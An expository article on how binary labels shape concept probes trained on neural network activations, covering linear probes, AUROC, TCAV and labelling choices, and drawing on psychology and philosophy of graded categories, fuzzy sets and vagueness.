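# Binary labels for graded and vague concepts in neural network probing

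## Concept probes and the labels they are trained on

A concept probe is a small statistical model that uses a neural network's internal state to predict whether the current input has some property that people have a word for, such as whether a sentence is formal or a photograph shows stripes. Researchers train the probe without changing the network. If the probe predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, they usually conclude that the internal state carries information about the property. Most such probes learn from binary labels, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Two values are enough for a property that is either present or absent. For example, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, used probes to predict whether White has a queen from the internal state of a network that compresses chess positions. Formality comes in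 degrees, so someone has to decide how formal a sentence must be to get a label of 1.

### Activations and linear probes

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. The list a layer produces for a given input is called the activation, h. In Llama-3-8B, a language model with 32 layers, h has 4,096 entries for each token (a word or a piece of one). A text therefore yields many activations per layer, and anyone building a probe has to pick one or combine them, for instance by averaging. They often pick the last token's activation because it is computed from the whole text.

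The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the vector of weights, b is the constant, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the label is 1. The probe score is the sum w·h, before the squeezing. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score grows as an input's activations lie further along it.

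Training means finding the w and b that best fit the labels. The usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss, which for one example with label y is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the probe outputs p = 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 when the label is 1 and about 2.30 when the label is 0. An optimiser lowers the average loss over the training set in steps, and at each step every example shifts w along its own activation by an amount proportional to y − p. The label affects training only through this difference. If a slightly stiff email and a royal proclamation are both labelled 1, both move the probe's output towards 1.

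The word "probe" in this sense comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which suggested thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points in a network. Classifiers on word vectors are slightly older, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces them to two papers from 2015. Alain and Bengio fitted probes at a series of points in ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent near the output. Later layers cannot contain information that the photograph lacked, but they change how easily a simple classifier can extract it. In Alain and Bengio's example, whether a picture of the savannah has a lion in it is at most one bit of information, and that bit is already in the pixels.

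The main argument for keeping probes linear is that a more powerful probe may learn to compute the property on its own, or memorise the training examples. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, tested for memorising by training the same probe on randomised labels and subtracting its performance on those from its performance on the real ones. This difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones. Other researchers reply that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. That is true, but the estimate reveals little about the form in which the network holds the information.

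Since a probe can fit its training data by accident, researchers test it on held-out data, which are examples set aside before training. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that fall on the right side of a cut-off on the probe's output, usually p = 0.5. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose two positive examples score 2.1 and 0.4, and two negative examples score 0.9 and −1.3. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Adding 5 to every score would not change the AUROC, but accuracy with a cut-off at zero would drop from 0.75 to 0.5.

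AUROC compares positives only with negatives, not with each other, so a probe can reach 1.0 while ranking the proclamation below the email. A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many positives when few false alarms are allowed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences. They report a mean AUROC of about 0.92 on six outside datasets, but their best probe caught only 43 per cent of the high-stakes cases when they allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of the others.

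Testing a probe on held-out data from the same source as its training data can greatly overstate how well it detects a concept. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious prompts scored 99.6 per cent on held-out prompts from its own source but 34.2 per cent on AdvBench, another collection of malicious prompts. This drop suggests that the probe had learned the wording of a particular dataset rather than harmfulness itself.

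### Concept activation vectors

In the work above, the network's designers or a benchmark often supplied the labels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let users of a trained network define their own concepts. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), starts with a set of examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's side.

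The rest of the method measures whether the network's output responds to the concept. Let z be the network's output for some class, such as "zebra", treated as a function of the activation h. The directional derivative ∇z(h)·v measures how fast that output rises when the activation moves a small step along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive. Even a meaningless set of photographs yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep a result only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. Using as few as 30 photographs per concept, they found that "arms" mattered more to a network's recognition of dumbbells than the other concepts they tried. This fits earlier pictures of what that network associates with the word "dumbbell".

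The positive examples are photographs that somebody chose as good illustrations of stripes. The negatives are random photographs, and some may contain a striped shirt. A label of 0 therefore means only that nobody chose the photograph to illustrate stripes, not that it has none. The TCAV score also uses only the sign of each derivative, though the paper notes that one could use the size as well.

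### The labelling function

Every probe of this kind depends on a labelling function ℓ, a rule or procedure that assigns each input x a label ℓ(x) ∈ {0, 1}. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) write that the dataset gives the concept's meaning "extensionally". So for the purposes of the probe, "formal" means whatever the items labelled 1 have in common that those labelled 0 lack. A dictionary definition matters only if it shaped the labels.

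Binary labels can misrepresent formality, danger and "about medicine", each in a different way. Formality is a matter of degree. A text message, a business letter and a treaty stand in a fairly clear order, but there is no obvious point at which formality begins. Danger also has degrees, but it has several facets too. A situation may threaten someone's life, savings or reputation, and it is not obvious how to weigh these threats against each other. "About medicine" has borderline cases. A report of a drug trial is about medicine and a recipe for soup is not, but a news item on hospital parking charges is hard to classify.

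For danger, the high-stakes dataset of McKenzie and colleagues makes the decisions inside ℓ unusually easy to see, because the paper documents them. The judge was GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The scale ran from 1, extremely low stakes, to 10, extremely high. If s(x) is the score that GPT-4o gave, then

ℓ(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ 8, ℓ(x) = 0 if s(x) ≤ 3

and ℓ is undefined in between, because the researchers threw out everything that scored 4 to 7. They also discarded items on which GPT-4o reported low confidence. (For the evaluation data the bar for confidence is 8 in one appendix and 6 in another, the sort of detail that seldom reaches a reader who sees only "high-stakes" and "low-stakes".) And they merged facets. The prompts that generated the training texts drew on 17 factors, among them permanent harm, financial consequences, loss of reputation and emotional vulnerability, and all of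 them ended up under the same 1.

Each label depends on five decisions that could have been made differently: who judges, on what scale, where the cut-off lies, which items are excluded, and which facets count as one concept. When the researchers checked GPT-4o against human annotators, they converted the human scores into binary labels with a single cut-off at 5, so the paper used two different labelling functions. They filtered the evaluation sets for ambiguity in the same way as the training data, so the AUROC of 0.92 describes performance on the clearer cases. The paper calls the concept "fuzzy, subjective and context-dependent" and acknowledges that the probes may simply reproduce GPT-4o's interpretation of it.

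A dataset can also be labelled without a graded scale. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) defined ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, had GPT-4o generate texts with and without each concept, and used a second GPT-4o prompt to relabel every text as present or absent. They refined that prompt until it agreed with at least 90 per cent of 360 or more hand-made labels. Because no one scored how much of a concept each text contained, later researchers cannot recover the degree from the labels or move the cutoff, as they could with the 1-to-10 scores in the high-stakes data.

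A binary label can hide differences of degree, borderline cases and disagreement between annotators. Degree is how much of the concept an item has, as when two letters are both formal but one is far more so. A borderline case is an item to which the concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and annotators may all agree that an item is borderline. Disagreement means that annotators give different answers, even though each may be sure of their own. In the human check of the high-stakes labels, pairs of annotators gave the same binary answer about 78 per cent of the time overall and about 58 per cent of the time on Aya Redteaming, a dataset of provocative prompts where the answer often depends on cultural background. These percentages do not show whether the annotators were unsure, drew the line in different places, or had different dangers in mind.

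### Why the labels are usually binary

Binary labels take annotators less time and instruction than ratings. This matters because each new concept needs its own labelled examples, and de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe data as generally the major cost of concept probing. Binary labels also make the metrics simpler to interpret. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, an accuracy of 0.5 means that the probe does no better than chance. Some metrics, such as AUROC, require two classes.

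Binary concepts also make it easy to build contrast pairs, two inputs that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated theirs from sentence templates taken from old books and kept only pairs with opposite labels. In one pair, a man announces that he aims for a million followers this year (ambition present) and a woman posts that her followers need to see something (ambition absent). The second sentence might also show a trace of ambition, but a binary label cannot record it.

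The mathematics does not require binary labels. The cross-entropy formula works with a y of 0.7 as well as a y of 1, which makes it possible to train on soft labels. Pálsson and Björnsson describe the choice between a classifier and a regression, which predicts a quantity, as depending on whether the concept is binary or continuous. Binary labels are convenient and often reasonable, depending on what the probe is for.

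### Three uses of a probe

The most familiar use of probes is detection, in which a probe is applied to a network's activations to flag when a concept appears. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly use linear probes to monitor toxicity, truthfulness and deception. Monitoring requires a decision about whether to flag each case, so binary labels have the right form. They can still be wrong for the purpose if their cut-off differs from the one the monitor's users would choose.

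Measurement requires more of a probe, because people read its score as an amount, such as how much more formal one text is than another or how much the danger has grown over a conversation. Abdelwahab and colleagues ran their probes word by word along three-paragraph stories and plotted how each concept "waxes and wanes" in the activations. Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and pinstripes ranked highest. Both results look sensible, but the labels behind them only separated examples of a concept from non-examples. A probe that separates two groups well does not necessarily rank the members of either group correctly.

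The last use is to find a direction to intervene on. If w points towards more of a concept, a researcher can steer the network by adding a multiple of w to the activation while it runs, then check whether the behaviour changes to match. A probe's success at detecting a concept does not guarantee that steering will work. Belinkov stresses that a probe may find information the network never uses, and cites one experiment in which adjusting activations with the help of a probe improved a language model's grammar on purpose-built test sentences, and another in which removing a property that probes could easily detect did not necessarily hurt the model much.

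Even where steering works, the best direction for it may differ from the best one for detection. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared families of directions in three language models, using binary labels for truthfulness and for the sentiment of reviews. Each family ranged from a direction adjusted for the spread of activations within each class to the plain difference in means, which is the average activation of the positives minus that of the negatives. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was nearer the difference in means than the best direction for detection was. Both tasks used the same labels, so the gap cannot come from the labelling. A high AUROC on binary labels is therefore mainly evidence about detection, and using the same probe to measure or steer requires a further test.

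## How people sort things under graded concepts

Labelling a sentence as formal or not formal means deciding whether it falls under a concept, and psychologists had studied such decisions for decades before anyone trained a probe. Until the 1970s, most of them held what Koriat and Sorka (2017) call the classical view. On this view, a concept is a list of attributes and its members are exactly the things that have all of them, so a yes-or-no label loses no information.

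Experiments in the 1970s gave two reasons to doubt this. People regard some members of a category as better examples than others. They also disagree with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about whether some items belong at all. Many early studies treated these as the same finding, although a penguin can be a worse example of a bird than a robin and still be fully a bird.

### Typicality and family resemblance

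In *On the internal structure of perceptual and semantic categories* (1973), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that the members of a category differ in how close they are to its best examples, which is called their typicality. According to Dieciuc (2019), the most common way to measure typicality is to name an item and a category and ask people how good an example the item is, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7. Rosch collected such ratings for ten categories for *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975). People rated oranges and apples as much better examples of fruit than tomatoes and olives, and chairs and sofas as much better examples of furniture than vases and telephones.

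Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the source of these differences. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had suggested that the things a word covers need have no element in common, and may hang together like a family, through overlapping resemblances. To test this, Rosch and Mervis took 20 items from each of six categories and gave 400 students 90 seconds per item to write down its attributes. Each item received 20 such lists, and two judges corrected the obvious errors. The researchers then counted, for each attribute a, how many of the category's 20 items had it. If this count is n(a), the family resemblance of an item i is

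F(i) = Σ n(a), summed over all the attributes of i

A vehicle with one attribute that 14 vehicles share and another that only 2 share would score 16. The ranking by F closely matched the ranking by typicality in every category:

| Category | Rank correlation of F with typicality | Attributes common to the five most typical items | Attributes common to the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
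| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

In four of the six categories, only one attribute held for all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people still feel sure a definition exists because they think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common. The correlations are probably high in part because the researchers picked items from the whole range between best and worst. They depend little on how the attributes were counted, since replacing each count with its logarithm gave values between 0.84 and 0.93. The pattern also held for pictures of single kinds of object, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. Someone who picks good examples of a concept as positives will therefore tend to pick items that share attributes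 the rest of the category lacks.

### Cups, bowls and bookends

A typicality rating doesn't show whether the item belongs to the category. The linguist William Labov tested this more directly in 1973 by showing people drawings of cup-like containers and asking them to name each one. In one series, the container grew wider while its depth stayed the same. Nearly everyone called the narrowest one a cup. As the width increased, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", but there was no single drawing at which the answers switched. "Bowl" became the more common answer at a smaller width when people imagined mashed potatoes in the container than when they imagined coffee.

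As Improbable Research's *Is it a Mug or Cup?* (2017) notes, Labov derived a mathematical definition of "cup" from the experiment. Let r be the amount by which the ratio of width to depth departs from 1. Up to a limit r₁ people always say "cup", beyond a higher limit r₂ they never do, and in between

P("cup") = (r₂ − r) / (r₂ − r₁)

so that halfway between the limits half of the answers are "cup". The lower limit depends on other features. A handle, or use for hot drinks, lets a container be wider and still count as a cup for certain.

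A group's answers can change gradually even if each person has a sharp boundary, because one person may stop calling a container a cup at a smaller width than another does. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, could check for this because they asked the same people twice. Thirty Princeton students answered yes or no to 540 pairs, such as apple–fruit, and did so again in a later session. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category on a ten-point scale. The students answering yes or no agreed with each other and kept to their answers on highly typical items, such as chairs as furniture, and on unrelated items, such as cucumbers as furniture. They disagreed with each other and often changed their answers on items of middling typicality, such as bookends as furniture. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, reports that up to 22 per cent of answers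 changed for borderline items.

If each student had applied a different fixed rule, that could explain why they disagreed with each other, but not why they changed their own answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and non-members. The students were still considerably more consistent with themselves than with each other, so some of the disagreement came from lasting differences between people.

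Some disagreement could also arise because people are thinking of different examples. Some knives are weapons and others are not, so two people may answer "Is a knife a weapon?" differently. Ten more students looked for pairs like this, in which the categories only overlap, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's published list omits the 48 pairs that at least one of them picked.

### Odd numbers that are better than others

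The most damaging objection to the typicality evidence came from *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983), which applied Rosch's methods to concepts with exact definitions. It tested odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure alongside sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable. People gave graded ratings for all eight, judging some odd numbers to be better examples than others. In a second experiment, people confirmed membership faster for the better examples in both kinds of category. Armstrong and colleagues then asked new participants whether membership was a matter of degree. The participants said it was not for concepts such as odd number, but then gave graded ratings anyway. Adults in studies of this kind have also called 400 a better even number than 798.

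400 and 798 are equally even, so differences in how people rate them as examples, or in how quickly people answer, do not by themselves show that membership is graded. This objection does not apply to McCloskey and Glucksberg's result, because their students judged membership rather than how good an example each item was. People who know what an odd number is do not change their minds about whether 447 is odd from one month to the next.

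To explain the ratings, Armstrong and colleagues outline a dual theory, in which a concept has a definition and a separate procedure for identifying its members. A grandmother, for example, is simply the mother of a parent. White hair and a rocking chair are typical of grandmothers and help people guess who is one, but they don't affect whether someone is a grandmother.

It is less clear that "fruit" or "furniture" has an underlying definition. Many people don't treat even parentage as decisive, though it seems a good candidate for what makes an animal a zebra. The psychologist James Hampton described an animal that was born to two zebras but, after a special diet, came to look and behave just like a horse. Only a third of the people he asked agreed that it was really a zebra.

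### Hampton's threshold model

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, argues that most everyday concepts, unlike terms such as "prime number", do not work by definition. In his model, a person represents a concept by a prototype, a set of weighted attributes that describes an average or idealised member. The person assesses how similar an item is to the prototype and judges it to be a member if the similarity passes a threshold. This yes-or-no judgement leaves out the degree of similarity, which a typicality rating includes.

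The boundary is unstable because people do not hold the threshold firmly in memory, and a change of context or perspective may alter how they weigh the attributes. If the threshold varies around some usual value, the share of yes answers should rise along an S-shaped curve as typicality increases, steeply near the threshold and hardly at all far above it. Hampton tested this on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, using 482 items in 17 categories. The correlation between typicality and the share of yes answers was 0.89. After adjusting the ratings for differences between the category lists, he fitted the curve

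P(yes) = Φ(0.57t − 2.91)

where t is the item's typicality on the ten-point scale and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. Raising t from 4 to 6 takes the predicted share of yes answers from 26 to 70 per cent. Raising it from 8 to 10 takes the share from 95 to 99.7 per cent. An item can thus become a much better example while its membership barely changes, which is the pattern one would expect for robins and penguins.

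Easy cases such as "Is a car an animal?" could produce a high correlation on their own, so Hampton repeated the comparison on the 324 items with between 5 and 95 per cent yes answers. His predictions still correlated with the observed shares at 0.85.

Hampton then examined the 36 items furthest from the curve. Fewer people called whales, porpoises and seals fish than typicality predicted, and more called tomatoes and olives fruit. Descriptions of the problem items by 20 other students suggested several causes. People give low typicality ratings to things they do not know well, such as lampreys, even when they accept them as members. They give high ratings to things merely associated with a category, such as orange juice with fruit. They also seem to give appearance more weight when rating typicality than when deciding on membership, especially for animals and plants. Hampton admits that he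 looked for these explanations after seeing the exceptions, and his four measures did not account for all the remaining variation.

The psychologist Lance Rips had meanwhile constructed cases in which judgements of similarity and membership favour different categories. He asked people about a range of objects, each midway between a category whose members hardly vary and one whose members vary a lot. An example would be a round object midway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza. Across all the objects, 69 per cent of the similarity judgements favoured the less variable category, but 63 per cent of the membership judgements favoured the more variable one. Hampton can explain this by a difference in thresholds, since something may have to be much more similar to the prototype to count as a quarter than to count as a pizza. He has more trouble explaining another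 of Rips's cases, in which chemicals turn a bird-like creature into something like an insect. People judged the result more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton criticises the design of that study but accepts that invented cases of this sort may break the usual link between similarity and membership. The model is therefore best read as an account of familiar things, where it does well, rather than of every concept.

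### Averages and ideals

A typicality rating can also measure something other than closeness to the average member. In 1985 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou compared ordinary categories, such as fruit, with categories that people form to serve a goal, such as things to eat on a diet. An item's similarity to the other members helped predict how good an example people thought it was in the ordinary categories, but not in the goal-based ones. Ratings in the goal-based categories depended on how close the item came to an ideal and how often people thought they encountered it as a member of the category. The ideal diet food has no calories, and few of the things that dieters eat come close to that, so the best example is an extreme member of the category rather than an average one.

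Ideals also influenced the ratings of ordinary categories, so a single list of typicality scores can mix closeness to the average with closeness to an extreme. Ratings of formal writing could mix the two in the same way. A business letter is probably closer to the average formal text, and a treaty closer to the ideal one. Two annotators could therefore agree on how formal each text is but disagree about which is the better example of formal writing.

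### What a labeller can expect

These experiments mostly tested students on nouns, and formality may behave differently because it orders texts in a way that "fruit" does not order foods. Still, the model predicts that yes-or-no labels will be least stable for items whose similarity to the prototype is near the threshold. Labels for clear members and unrelated items should be mostly stable, even if the clear members differ greatly from one another.

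Labels will also be unstable when there are reasons both for and against putting an item in a category. Some of Hampton's students said that sharks, stingrays and seahorses were fish "only technically speaking", while others said that technically they were not. A news item on hospital parking charges is likely to divide annotators similarly, because it is clearly connected with medicine but arguably not about it.

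Giving annotators more context may not settle borderline cases. In an experiment Hampton describes running with Danièle Dubois, some people classified borderline items with the help of an elaborate scenario and others without one. The scenario made no difference to how much people disagreed with one another or contradicted themselves. Labov's mashed potatoes suggest that context can move a boundary, though without necessarily making it sharper. Asking annotators about the same items again after a few weeks at least distinguishes those who waver from those who consistently draw the line in a different place from others.

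Researchers can't always recover membership judgements by applying a cut-off to typicality ratings. In Hampton's plot for fish, the share of people who called an item a fish ranged from 20 to 90 per cent among items with typicality between 5 and 6, so no cut-off would reproduce the membership judgements. The wording of a scale can also give bad examples and non-examples the same score. Rosch and Mervis told their raters to give a 7, the worst score, to a picture that fitted the category very poorly "or is not a member at all".

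Membership votes cannot replace typicality ratings, because nearly everyone votes yes on anything well above the threshold. Neither measures degree directly. To find out how formal a text is, a labeller should ask "How formal is this?" rather than "Is this formal?" or "How good an example of formal writing is this?"

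## What a number between zero and one can mean

When annotators answer "How formal is this?" on a scale, a researcher can rescale their ratings to run from 0 to 1 and train a probe on them. Labels between 0 and 1 can also come from counting votes or from asking one person how sure they are. A label of 0.5 can therefore mean a rating in the middle of the scale, an evenly split vote, or one person's uncertainty, and the number alone doesn't show which.

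### Four meanings of 0.5

A label of 0.5 may be a degree of membership, the extent to which the concept applies to the item. A text with a degree of 0.5 is halfway between formal and not formal, and everyone may agree that it is. The label may instead be a vote share. If k of n annotators answer yes, the vote share is k/n, which describes the annotators as much as the text. Or it may be one annotator's confidence, the probability that this person assigns to the concept's applying. Someone who has seen only the first word of a letter may be 50 per cent sure that it is formal without thinking it half-formal. Finally, it may be a rescaled mean rating. On a scale from 1 to K with a mean rating of r, the label is

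m = (r − 1) / (K − 1)

so a mean of 3 on a five-point scale becomes 0.5.

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, warns against reading a vote share as a degree of membership. If 60 per cent of people call chess a sport, each of them may be unsure and have a 0.6 chance of saying yes, or 60 per cent may firmly believe it and the rest firmly deny it. He thinks a mixture is most likely, since people in McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment changed some of their own answers but disagreed with each other more often.

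A rating of how much of a property something has also differs from a degree of membership in a category. Hampton illustrates this with the notes of a piano. Bass notes are clearly not high, and notes in the middle of the keyboard become more likely to count as high as the pitch rises. Above some point every note is high, although the pitch keeps rising. So a rescaled mean rating of 0.5 marks the middle of the annotators' scale, which may not be the point where "formal" half applies.

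Suppose ten annotators rate four texts for formality from 1 to 5, and the form has no "cannot tell" option. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far the ratings typically lie from their mean.

| Text | Ratings | Mean | Label | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email that everyone finds half-formal | ten 3s | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A polite work message, casual by some people's standards and formal by others' | five 1s, five 5s | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
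| A letter cut off after "Dear" | ten 3s, all guesses | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A letter in ornate legal vocabulary that opens with "hiya" | ten 3s, each a compromise | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Training pushes the probe's output towards 0.5 on all four texts, but only the email is a good example of middling formality. For the work message, 0.5 is a fair summary of the group's opinions, although nobody in the group holds that view. The cut-off letter may have been very formal or not formal at all, so it is safer to leave it out. The letter with the legal vocabulary has one facet of formality strongly and lacks another, which a single value of 0.5 doesn't show. The SD distinguishes the work message from the other three texts but cannot distinguish those three from each other.

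### Fuzzy sets

The standard mathematics for degrees of membership comes from *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965). Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer, pointed out that dogs clearly belong to the class of animals and rocks clearly do not, while the status of starfish and bacteria is ambiguous. (Biologists would disagree with him about the starfish.) A fuzzy set A has a membership function f that assigns each object x a grade f(x) between 0 and 1. For the set of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggests these grades:

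f(1) = 0, f(5) = 0.01, f(10) = 0.2, f(100) = 0.95, f(500) = 1

An ordinary set is the special case in which every grade is 0 or 1, as with a binary labelling function. Zadeh describes the grades as precise but subjective, and insists that a fuzzy set is "completely nonstatistical". The grade of 0.2 for the number 10 measures how well "much greater than 1" fits it. The grade is not a probability, because we know exactly which number it is.

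Zadeh defines "not", "and" and "or" by simple rules:

- the grade of x in "not A" is 1 − f(x)
- the grade of x in "A and B" is the smaller of its two grades
- the grade of x in "A or B" is the larger of its two grades

If a text is formal to degree 0.7 and about medicine to degree 0.4, the degree to which it is both is 0.4, the smaller of the two. Zadeh justifies this rule for "and" by analogy with ordinary sets, where the overlap of two sets is the largest set that both contain. One fuzzy set contains another if its grades are never lower, so taking the smaller grade for each object gives the largest fuzzy set that both original sets contain.

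These rules can fail for other kinds of number. If 70 per cent of annotators call a text formal and 40 per cent say it is about medicine, the share who accept both can be anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent. Taking the smaller number gives only the upper limit. Anyone combining labels in this way therefore needs to know how the numbers were produced. *Measurement of Membership Functions*, a review chapter, makes the related point that different interpretations of a membership function call for different methods of obtaining one from people.

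It is also hard to say what makes a particular grade correct. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith asked what could justify a degree of 0.85 rather than 0.91. Hampton concedes that no existing theory of measurement would determine such numbers, but replies that people could have raised the same objection to temperature before there were thermometers, when they could tell that one thing was hotter than another but had no exact scale. For now, the order of two grades is easier to defend than the distance between them.

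Zadeh also describes a way to turn grades back into categories using two levels. An item x belongs to A if its grade reaches the higher level, does not belong if its grade is at or below the lower one, and is indeterminate in between. McKenzie and colleagues assigned their high-stakes labels in this way but discarded the indeterminate items.

### Striped apples

Zadeh's rules give odd results for borderline items. If "the email is formal" is true to degree 0.5, so is "the email is not formal". The rules then make "the email is formal and not formal" half true, though most people would call it a contradiction and plainly false. They also make "the email is formal or not formal" only half true, though it looks like a truth of logic.

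In 1981 Osherson and Smith used these cases to argue against combining fuzzy sets with prototype theory, the view that people classify things by their similarity to a typical example. They also objected that, under the rule for "and", nothing can be a striped apple to a higher degree than it is an apple. Yet an apple covered in bold stripes might score 0.3 as an example of an apple, because apples seldom look like that, and close to 1 as an example of a striped apple.

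The semanticists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee replied in *Prototype theory and compositionality* (1995) that most of the problems come from fuzzy logic and disappear if one replaces it with supervaluation theory. In this theory, a vague word such as "tall" is true of some people, false of others, and undefined for those in the middle. A completion fills this gap by counting each person in the middle as either tall or not tall. A sentence is true if it is true in every completion, and false if it is false in every completion. "He is tall and not tall" is false in every completion, so it is false even of a borderline man.

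Kamp and Partee then define the degree to which a man is tall as the proportion of completions in which he counts as tall. Without further rules, this would be 0.5 for every borderline man, since each completion that includes him is matched by one that leaves him out. They therefore exclude any completion in which a man counts as tall while a taller man does not. If the borderline region runs from 170 to 180 centimetres and the dividing line is equally likely to fall anywhere in it, a man of 172 centimetres is tall to degree 0.2. People seem to respect orderings of this kind. Hampton reports an experiment in which participants classified pairs of colours near the boundary between blue and purple and violated the order only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials.

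The striped apple is still a problem under this change of logic. Something is an apple in every completion in which it is a striped apple, so its degree for "striped apple" still cannot be higher than its degree for "apple". Kamp and Partee conclude that degree of membership and goodness of example need separate accounts. An apple with stripes is fully an apple and fully a striped apple, so both degrees of membership are 1, which is within the limit. Only its scores as an example break the limit. A researcher therefore cannot find the best examples of formal medical writing by combining ratings of how good an example each text is of formal writing and of medical writing.

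Hampton thinks that similarity to a prototype can account for both quantities, and he has two objections to the supervaluation account. The first is that it replaces one vague boundary with two, at the start and end of the borderline region. The second is that it needs a way to order cases, and "fruit" has no measure as simple as height is for "tall". More people call tomatoes and avocados fruit than call pumpkins and olives fruit, and Hampton sees no way to explain this without appealing to similarity again. "Formal" is probably closer to "tall" in having a simple ordering, while "about medicine" is probably closer to "fruit".

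### What is the label of a borderline item?

An old puzzle, the sorites paradox, underlies the disagreement about logic. A man who is 1 metre tall is not tall. If a man is not tall, then neither is one who is a tenth of a millimetre taller. Applying this rule 10,000 times implies that a man who is 2 metres tall is not tall either. Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong, and their answers imply different labels for a borderline item.

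If truth comes in degrees, each step is very nearly true, and the small shortfalls add up. The right label for a half-formal email is then a number such as 0.5, and there is no further fact about whether the email is formal. Supervaluationists hold that the general rule is false because it fails at some height in every completion, though the height varies. On their view, "the email is formal" is neither true nor false, so the email has no label, although Kamp and Partee's counting method can still assign it a degree. Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that "tall" has an exact boundary whose position nobody can know. On their view, the email's label is either 0 or 1, and 0.5 can only express our ignorance of which it is.

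A believer in degrees of truth who labels a case 0.5, an epistemicist who considers both labels equally likely and a supervaluationist who averages over completions could all train the same probe. This is because cross-entropy loss is linear in the label y, so averaging the loss over labels of 0 and 1 in equal proportions gives exactly the loss for y = 0.5.

People who hold these three views of vagueness would evaluate the same probe differently. If the probe outputs 0.9 for the half-formal email, someone who believes in degrees of truth will count this as an error of 0.4. An epistemicist has to allow that the probe may be right, and a supervaluationist has reason to leave the email out of any test that needs true labels. Annotators' hesitation over borderline items doesn't show which view is right, because we should expect it under all three.

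### Middling averages in word norms

Researchers who use mean ratings often assume that an item whose mean is in the middle of the scale has a moderate amount of the property. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, checked this for concreteness, the extent to which people experience what a word refers to through the senses. He used norms, the average ratings that psychologists use to choose words for experiments. About 25 people had rated each of 40,000 English words from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete).

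A 3 on this scale can mean different things. As Pollock points out, a rater may have seen and heard what the word refers to but never touched, smelled or tasted it. Or the word may have one concrete sense and one abstract one, like "deed", which can be a legal document or an action. Or the rater may associate the word with sensory experience only some of the time.

Pollock plotted the mean and SD of all 14,592 nouns. When the mean is 3, the SD can be anywhere from 0 (everyone answers 3) to about 2 (half answer 1 and half answer 5). Only a handful of nouns had a mean near 3 and an SD even slightly below 1, and many with means between 1.5 and 4.5 had SDs well above 1. If a word has a mean of 2, which looks fairly abstract, and an SD above 1, at least one person must have rated it 4 or 5, because ratings of 1 to 3 with that mean cannot spread so far.

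Pollock concludes that raters tended to avoid the 3 and treat the question as binary. The means and SDs show that raters disagreed, but they alone do not establish that raters split into two camps. If equal numbers of people chose each of the five answers, the SD would be about 1.4, also well above 1. Individual ratings are needed to distinguish a wide spread from a split. Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde used individual ratings in *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* to study 500 nouns with means between 2.90 and 3.31, alongside 500 from each end of the scale. They too report high disagreement about the mid-scale nouns, with specific patterns in how the raters differed.

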